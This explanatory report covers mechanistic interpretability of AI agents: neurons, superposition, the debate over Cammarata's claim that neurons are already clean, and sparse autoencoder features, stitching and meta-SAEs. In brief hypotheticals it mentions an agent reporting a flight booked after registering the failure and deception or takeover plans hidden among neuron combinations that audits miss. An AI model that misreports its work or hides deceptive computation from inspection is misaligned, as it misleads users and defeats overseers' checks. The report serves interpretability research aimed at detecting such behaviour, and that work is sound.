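# Decomposing AI agents into modules, subagents and features: can a fixed set of parts explain behaviour?

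## What it means to decompose an AI agent

To decompose an AI agent is to divide it into parts and explain how those parts together produce what the agent does. Engineers routinely do this with cars and computer programs. It is harder for the neural networks inside today's AI agents, because nobody designed their parts. Developers choose a training process, which sets billions of numbers in the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies these mechanisms, works by reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test the hypothesis. The later steps depend on how the network is divided, so it matters a good deal whether any one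 division is stable enough to rely on.

### Networks, agents and ablation

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The calculation runs in stages called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function called a nonlinearity. One common nonlinearity, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its activations, and unlike the weights, they change with the input. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its output is one activation.

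Most language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results to it. Some results come from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the rest come from blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons, which work on each token separately.

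A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software feeds it inputs, carries out the tool calls it writes and returns the results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this software a harness or scaffold, and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Every such agent can therefore be divided easily into a harness and a model. People wrote the harness and can read it, but the model itself is harder to decompose.

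The basic experiment there is ablation: remove a part, or set it to zero, and see what changes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, place it within a more general measure, the indirect effect of a part *z* on some measure *m* of the output:

IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

Here *x* is the input, *z*₁ is the part's value on a normal run, and "do" means that the experimenter sets it to *z*₂ instead, which may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a different input. If *m* is the probability of the right answer, the indirect effect is how much the intervention lowers that probability. A large effect is good evidence that the part matters, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other attention heads sometimes compensate when an experimenter removes one.

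### Features, modules and subagents

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. For example, a network that sorts tomatoes may contain an activation, or a weighted mix of activations, that rises with the redness of a photograph. Researchers call such a mix a direction because, if a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point, an increase in redness corresponds to movement along a particular line. However, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for what the network represents (the content) and for the thing inside the network that represents it (the vehicle).

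There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding network may have learned that chemists don't yet have a concept for. They used the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add a causal condition by defining a feature as a structure in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also influences the behaviour connected with it.

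A module is a part that performs one function and can be damaged with little effect on other functions. For example, if a car's brakes fail, the radio still plays. A double dissociation also includes the reverse case, in which the radio breaks and the brakes still work. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats modularity as a precondition for decomposing a network, because a network without distinct parts that do different things on different inputs has no separable functional units to find.

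Modules in ordinary software let an engineer analyse, repair or reuse one component without re-examining the rest. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tried to define when a network that classifies inputs can be divided in the same way. They require the reassembled parts to agree with the original network on nearly all inputs close to its decision boundary, where a tiny change in the input flips the answer. The parts must also overlap little, and each must be smaller than the original. Both requirements are needed, because a full copy of the network would meet the first, and an arbitrary cut can produce distinct parts that get the answers wrong.

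A subagent is a part that is itself described as having beliefs, goals or preferences. For example, when an alarm rings at six, people often say that part of them wants to go for the run they planned and part of them wants to sleep. Unlike modules and features, subagents are described in the same terms as the whole person, which is both the appeal of the idea and the source of most objections to it. One system can contain all three kinds of part. A module may work with thousands of features, and subagents, if they exist, may each span several modules.

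### Five tests for a fixed set of parts

Suppose that someone offers a list of parts as the foundation for explaining an agent. The list should meet five conditions:

- Uniqueness: other methods, or other runs of the same method, find the same parts.
- Completeness: the list leaves out nothing that matters.
- Atomicity: the parts do not split further.
- Causal relevance: changing a part changes behaviour as predicted.
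- Persistence: the parts survive further training and new contexts.

These criteria were put together for this report and are not a standard in the field. Uniqueness, completeness and atomicity come from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, who call a set of units "canonical" if it has all three. They studied sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few items in a large learned dictionary. Their examples show how easily atomicity fails. For pictures of circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue, a small dictionary can have six items, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two per picture. A larger dictionary can have nine items, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one per picture. The pressure to use few items at a time therefore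 favours compound items over their components. In a real model, they found an item for "Einstein" that broke down into items including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The reasons for demanding a unique decomposition are partly practical. *Position* (2025), a paper on consistency in sparse autoencoders, observes that if every training run yields different features, researchers must find, label and understand them again each time. A feature that appears in only one run may also be an accident of that run's random starting point. Williams and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to demand uniqueness. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the one true level, and the search for a network's "ground truth" features assumes, without argument, that networks do have one.

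Other researchers use different criteria. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides the weights instead of the activations. It requires that the pieces add up to the original weights, that each input uses as few pieces as possible, and that each piece is simple. None of these conditions by itself requires two runs to produce the same pieces. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation, which include completeness, stability and causal validity but not atomicity. They also ask whether humans can understand the result. This report's criteria leave that out because a part might be real yet have no name in any human language, a possibility that Barez and colleagues also allow.

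A decomposition can pass some of these tests and fail others. A network's layers, for example, are the same for anyone who opens it and together make up the whole network, but each layer holds many features and so is far from atomic. Passing is also usually a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, a set of connected units that carry out a computation, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for. On persistence, they note that steering vectors, directions that an experimenter adds to the activations to push behaviour one way, often weaken on tasks that are related to the original one but distinct from it, and nothing signals the failure.

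### One output, two sets of parts

Even a system of two neurons can have more than one decomposition. If neuron A has activation 3 and neuron B has activation 1 on some input, and the next layer weights them by 1 and 2, the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Rotating the activations (3, 1) and the weights (1, 2) 45 degrees clockwise, as arrows on a plane, changes the activations to (2√2, −√2) and the weights to (3/√2, 1/√2). These values describe two new parts, P and Q, which give the same output, 6 − 1 = 5.

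| | Neurons A and B | Rotated parts P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3 and 1 | about 2.83 and −1.41 |
| Weights | 1 and 2 | about 2.12 and 0.71 |
| Contributions to the output | 3 and 2 | 6 and −1 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Output without A, or without P | 2 | −1 |
| Output without B, or without Q | 3 | 6 |

The output stays the same because this kind of sum of products depends only on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them, and turning both arrows together changes neither. For any rotation *R*, (*R***w**) · (*R***a**) = **w** · **a**. This is true for every input and every angle of rotation, so there are infinitely many pairs of parts to choose from. Elhage and colleagues give a more general version, in which applying any invertible linear transformation to the activations and its inverse to the weights that follow produces an identical model with different axes.

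The two columns show the same behaviour but explain it differently. A and B both push the output up, whereas one of P and Q pushes it past its final value and the other holds it back. If the output were a tendency to comply with harmful requests, an investigator using P and Q would report a restraining part, and one using A and B would report none. More experiments of the same sort would not settle the disagreement, because both descriptions are complete and both correctly predict what happens when someone removes one of their parts.

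### Why neurons have a special claim

So far the next layer has read the activations directly. If a ReLU is applied to each of the two units first, the original and rotated systems no longer give the same output. The original values, 3 and 1, are positive, so they pass through unchanged and still give 5. Of the rotated values, 2.83 passes through but −1.41 becomes zero, so the output is 6. Elhage and colleagues say that such a nonlinearity "breaks the symmetry", and they call the resulting special axes a privileged basis. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for an axis in such a basis.

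*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates a classical result that limits which linear transformations give the same answer whether they are applied before or after the nonlinearity. For the ReLU, and for any smooth nonlinearity that is not just a straight line, such a transformation can only reorder the neurons and rescale them one by one, so it cannot mix them as a rotation would. With the ReLU the scaling factors must be positive, and with some other common functions even rescaling is impossible. Gated layers, used in model families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, multiply two lists of activations together. The result does not directly cover them, but their hidden units also allow only reordering and rescaling.

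Experiments partly support this. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), researchers applied a random rotation to the first layer of an image classifier, before the nonlinearity, and then retrained the network. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports experiments with new activation functions that privileged directions other than the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered only around the new directions. This suggests that neurons have their privileged status because of the function applied to them, and would lose it under a different one.

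The claim does not extend to the individual axes of the residual stream, which carries much of the information in a transformer, because no neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity acts on the stream. A privileged basis also only makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it, and a network may represent more features than it has neurons (superposition). The 2023 experiments also found that the neurons of separately trained networks did not match up well with one another. The neurons within one network are a definite set of parts, but a second training run may well produce a different set.

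Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that sparsity can single out one decomposition, as a nonlinearity can. Suppose that a network's activations are exact sums of features from a well-behaved list, with at most *K* features in use on any input, and that the inputs are varied enough to exercise every combination of *K* features. Then no other well-behaved list can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per input, and any shorter list must use at least twice as many on some input. This would establish uniqueness if real models met the assumptions, but the theorem does not show that they do, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

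### Explaining and predicting what an agent does

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal such as controlling it. Behavioural testing covers only the situations someone thought to try. Explaining a network through its parts is supposed to predict behaviour in other situations too, but whether it does depends on the parts. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a safety team reports that it found no deception circuit in a model, but its analysis covered only 30% of the computation. Such a circuit may be in the other 70%, so an honest report would state how much the team had examined.

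Agents make this harder because their behaviour runs over many steps, while most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. Anthropic mentions an agent that might finish with the message "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. The harness may have dropped the tool call, which an engineer can find in the logs. The model may have misread the airline's reply. Or some part of the model may have registered the failure and the model reported success anyway, which would be far more worrying and need a different repair. To establish this last explanation, an investigator would need to identify the part and show by intervention that it has the function its label describes. To rely on the finding after another round of training, the investigator would also need to confirm that the part is still there.

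## Neurons as the basic parts

Neurons were the first parts of a network that researchers tried to interpret. Every network has them, and they form a definite set because the nonlinearity is applied to each one separately. In early image models, some neurons fired for things a person could name, such as a curve or a dog's snout. If every neuron had one such meaning, researchers could label them one at a time and then work out how the network combines them.

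A neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model, became the standard example of why neurons might not work as basic parts. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four co-authors presented it in *Zoom In* (2020). It responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to the description quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it responds to several apparently unrelated things. It is a poor basis for an explanation because an investigator who sees it fire still doesn't know whether the network has found a cat or a car.

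Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that result and another from a project he had started at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%.

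### How superposition works

Most of the field came to explain polysemantic neurons by superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, at the price of some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small trained networks, and the simplest case is easy to work through by hand. Three features share two dimensions. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

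**w**₁ = (1, 0)  **w**₂ = (−½, √3/2)  **w**₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores an input by adding the arrows of its active features. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the other arrows it is cos 120° = −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, the readout is (1, −0.5, −0.5) instead of the correct (1, 0, 0). The two values of −0.5 are interference, which a ReLU removes completely.

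| Active features | Stored point | Readout | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When two features are active, each reduces the other to half strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the network represents the input the same way as one with no active features.

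How well this works depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide on about 0.03% of inputs, and the network correctly reads about 99% of the inputs with any active feature. If each feature is active half the time, the network misreads half of all inputs. Superposition therefore suits rare features, such as topics, most of which are absent from any given sentence. It also works better in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

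Superposition would make individual units polysemantic. In the example, the first coordinate goes up for feature 1 and down for features 2 and 3, though the three features may have nothing in common. But a polysemantic unit doesn't necessarily mean there is superposition, because a unit can also look polysemantic when the investigator has chosen the wrong axes. The rotated parts P and Q in the previous section each mixed two neurons even though there were enough dimensions. A rotation would fix that, but no rotation can separate three features in two dimensions, which is why researchers who accepted superposition began to use sparse autoencoders to decompose the activations.

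### Recursive generalization

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped propose superposition but has since concluded that he and others misread the evidence for it. His alternative working hypothesis is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and during training takes on others that develop from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic. Under superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so the grouping is close to arbitrary. If recursive generalization is right, the network groups things it treats as similar, and the grouping is a clue to what it has learned.

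Cammarata proposes that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Other images can test this explanation, which would be easy to invent afterwards. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also fires for a pool table's corner and the front end of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they share. The V shape may well explain why one neuron responds to both, but it does not help an investigator tell from this neuron alone which of them is in the picture.

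*Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The paper interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had stored the car feature in a combination of neurons from which later neurons could read it back. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that nothing reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

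Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 are better evidence, since they don't depend on how anyone interprets a single neuron. He kept the model size and training data the same but made architectural changes that help deep layers learn. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer, but 99–100% were easy to interpret after retraining. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks combine unrelated things in the same neurons when they run out of room, the small versions should have done this the most. The result therefore counts against superposition as the explanation of InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret layers. It is less clear how far it applies to language models,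 which deal with a much wider range of concepts than image classifiers.

### Counting neurons with one main job

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

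A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in the gated layers of a Qwen model have two poles because their activation is a product:

*a* = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**)

Here **x** is the list of activations that the layer reads, **g** and **u** are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The first factor is a gate that stays close to zero unless **g** · **x** is positive. The second factor can have either sign, so when the gate is open, the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when negative. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two poles with one job each. The 90% figure is therefore a weaker claim than 90% of whole neurons would be. If the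 two poles of a neuron were independent, for example, only about 81% of neurons would have a single main job at each pole.

The percentages also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and one for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats. The percentages depend too on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Cammarata doubts that a single score matters much, but he kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. In small samples that he studied more closely, counting strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but that is an easier standard to meet than having one main job.

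Some apparent second functions of neurons turned out to be failures of the tools used to study them. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to fire on unrelated text until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding words. In another model, a neuron for "pr" also fired on encoded web addresses and some Bengali, but the decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both contained "pr" words.

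The models, the tools and the standard all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the increase does not measure progress. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to recheck GPT-2 XL, which keeps the model constant, and put the share of neurons with one main meaning at about 70% in a random sample of 500. But the 2023 project used a different standard, which required a written explanation to predict how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron may have a main meaning that people recognise and still fire at strengths that no short description predicts.

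### Predicting when neurons fire

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) aims to test descriptions in this more demanding way. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, which is the technical companion to his essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

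*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), describes a test of how many neurons matter at once. For each token, the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts were kept in each layer and the rest were set to zero. A further expert that is always active was left untouched. Removing these weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, by 2.9%. An explanation of what happens on one token can therefore leave out most of these neurons with only a modest average increase in loss, though it would still have to cover thousands of them across dozens of layers. The result does not show that the model could do without 92% of its expert neurons, because different tokens use different neurons.

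Tigges and colleagues then looked at how many roles each neuron has. For a given firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and they grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Firings on two texts that look unrelated can therefore belong to the same mode if the network handles the texts in the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

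AI research agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. This test is fairly easy, because the description "the *Titanic*" would separate passages about the *Titanic* from random ones even if the neuron fired for every shipwreck.

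In a harder test, based on ablation, the researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced it with activations simulated from its description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. The agents also used descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that can do this identifies something that drives the neuron, though other things may drive it too.

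None of these scores shows that neurons are better parts than arbitrary mixtures of neurons, which might score just as well. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures. *Autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early comparison in a language model, found that learned features did better than both neurons and random directions. Part of their advantage could have come from a built-in threshold that filters out weak activations, but the features still did better without it. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, and the margin over these baselines is better evidence for neurons than the 95% or the 73% alone.

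Transcoders provide further evidence for treating neurons as basic parts. A transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce the output of a block of neurons using a few active items from a learned dictionary. Training can place those items along any direction, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of them line up with a single neuron, in both their input and output directions, and fire when that neuron fires. A random direction would be very unlikely to match a neuron this closely. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

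### The dispute over what counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*).

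*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. These seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. If the neuron does detect Italian products, it had a single meaning all along and the observer had missed it. But a resourceful observer can find something in common among almost any five things, so the proposed meaning must also correctly predict what will and won't make the neuron fire. An Italian product nobody has tried yet should make it fire, and a similar French one should not. The V-shape hypothesis passed some tests of this kind, but an auditor who approves a label after reading a neuron's top examples has not yet tested it this way.

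Cammarata replies that the number of jobs matters less than why they share a neuron. He would treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and he has come to see neurons less as nouns than as gates, which let some things through and keep others out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what a neuron outputs, which is easier to measure. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel. These inputs have nothing in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper and tradition names John as the Gospel's author. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the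 time or less.

This partly answers the objection, because an arbitrary mixture should also show up in the output. However, "John" is a single word with two unrelated referents, so an investigator can't tell from this neuron whether the model is representing hacking or the Bible without also looking at the others.

Nanda's second objection is that even if researchers understand some of what each neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that their picture is complete. As an example of such a combination, he describes a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but researchers could not detect the plan from either one. No one could check every combination by hand, because the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs and far more numerous larger groups. The three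 features at 120 degrees are a small example of the same problem, since the first coordinate is −½ for both feature 2 and feature 3, and only the second coordinate distinguishes them.

Defenders of neurons agree that combinations of neurons matter, but they think researchers can read them. Tigges and colleagues trace how neurons drive one another, and their modes depend on those connections. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata expects the work to become easier as it proceeds, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative. These replies make it plausible that researchers can read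 many combinations once they know where to look. They don't provide the guarantee Nanda asks for, which would have to cover combinations nobody has thought to examine.

### Neurons and the five tests

Within one network, neurons do well on uniqueness because the architecture determines which neurons there are. Their labels are less stable, because automated explanations can change with the dataset used to produce them. A later section covers separately trained networks, which are a harder case.

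Completeness is harder to achieve. A model's neurons together make up everything its multilayer perceptrons compute, but not the work of its attention heads. An explanation that lists every neuron would be useless, so the practical question is how few are enough. inneratom-ai applied the 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that was enough in the mixture-of-experts model, so Tigges and colleagues' headline figure does not describe language models in general.

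A small rise in average loss could also hide a complete failure on rare inputs, which may be the ones a safety investigator cares about. The descriptions also work less well outside a neuron's extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, which account for most of its influence.

Neurons did less well in a study of an older model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons on two measures, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. Results from transcoders suggest that something similar may be true of language models. The transcoder features that did not match a neuron represented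 many additional interpretable concepts, and an adjustment to training made them combinations of a few neurons. But these features varied from one training run to the next, so they cover more concepts without providing a unique set of parts.

Neurons are not atomic, since a neuron with several modes has parts. Recursive generalization itself describes how a neuron comes to have those parts. Researchers split the weights of single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it into separate directions. Ablating one direction stopped the neuron from responding to one kind of input, or from promoting one concept, but left its other functions intact.

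The evidence is strongest for causal relevance. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, and used them to steer open models about as well as trained methods do. The same kind of neuron detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Predictions about ablation are less reliable. Facts usually depend on many neurons, so removing one may not change the answer, even if its label is perfectly accurate.

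Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The fine-tuned models reused functions that their neurons had acquired earlier. This helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in them.

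## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

A network's architecture fixes its neurons, but the parts in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are learned in a separate training process. Researchers record a language model's activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a given layer, and train the SAE to reconstruct them from its dictionary, whose items they call latents. If the model holds its features in superposition, a latent may pick out a single feature where a neuron would mix several. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe the larger hope behind this work, that a full list of a model's features might let a developer check that the model will never lie. They point out that this hope seems to assume that the network has a single objective decomposition and that SAEs can find it.

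### How an SAE works

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns a list of activations **x** into a much longer list **f**, the sparse code, which has one number for each latent:

**f** = σ(**E****x** + **e**)

The function σ, often a ReLU, leaves most of these numbers at zero. The second half, the decoder, uses the code to rebuild the activations:

**x̂** = **D****f** + **d**

Each latent has its own column in **D**, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The rebuilt activations are therefore a weighted sum of a few directions, plus a constant. Training adjusts **E**, **D**, **e** and **d** to reduce a loss with two main terms:

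loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ*S*(**f**)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real and the rebuilt activations. The second is a sparsity penalty. In the classic version, *S*(**f**) is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations. Without a sparsity penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents at once, too many for anyone to interpret.

The researcher's choice of λ affects which features the SAE finds. Suppose one feature is present with strength *s* and one latent points exactly along its direction. If the latent's activation is *a*, the loss is (*s* − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is lowest when *a* = *s* − λ/2, or when *a* = 0 if the feature is weaker than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE records a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and misses any feature weaker than 0.1.

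Newer designs avoid some of this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, but the researcher has to choose *k*. BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

### Splitting and absorption

The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. GPT-2 Small has 768 activations per token in its residual stream, and Leask and colleagues studied SAEs for it with 768 to 98,304 latents. As a dictionary grows, broad latents often split into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. Researchers can't choose the size by minimising reconstruction error alone, because a dictionary with one latent for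 every training example would have no error but would describe nothing general.

The sparsity penalty also favours latents for compounds such as "blue square", as the earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows. The network there stores features 1 and 2 together as the point (0.5, 0.87). Latents for the separate features would each need an activation of 1 to reconstruct that point, for a total penalty of 2λ. A fourth latent in the direction of the point could reconstruct it alone, with a penalty of λ. If the pair is common enough, an SAE with spare latents will lower its loss by adding the fourth, even though the network has only three features.

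Absorption is a related problem, and Paulo and Belrose give an example from earlier research. An SAE has a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". Both ought to fire on "lion", but the SAE can use fewer active latents if the specific latent's direction includes the first-letter information and the general latent stays at zero. The general latent then has an exception that isn't reflected in its label. Someone who ablated it to stop the model from using first letters might find that the model still used the first letter of "lion". A latent labelled "deception" could have similar gaps wherever a particular sort of deception had its own latent.

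### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues designed one experiment to test whether SAE dictionaries are complete and another to test whether their latents are atomic. The completeness test, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same layer. This is easy because an SAE's output is a sum, and an extra latent is one more term. If the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction improves, and they call it a novel latent. If the smaller SAE already has something similar, the sum includes the same information twice and the reconstruction gets worse. They call this a reconstruction latent and swap it in for its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it.

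Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2, they treated a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents were missing from the smaller SAE, which had 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where it fired, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

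Leask and colleagues used stitching to move step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. Adding novel latents and swapping in reconstruction latents each improved the reconstruction on average. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, not just too coarse. However, stitching can't show that any dictionary is complete, because training a larger one could always reveal more novel latents.

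Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were compounds. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four for each direction. The "Einstein" latent broke down into expected parts, such as "scientist" and "Germany", as well as astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

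They checked these labels by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the right latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size, so the larger dictionary seems to contain compounds of what a smaller one finds. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. The other 45% may well include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. If so, "Einstein" is partly a compound and partly something new.

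### Different features from different seeds

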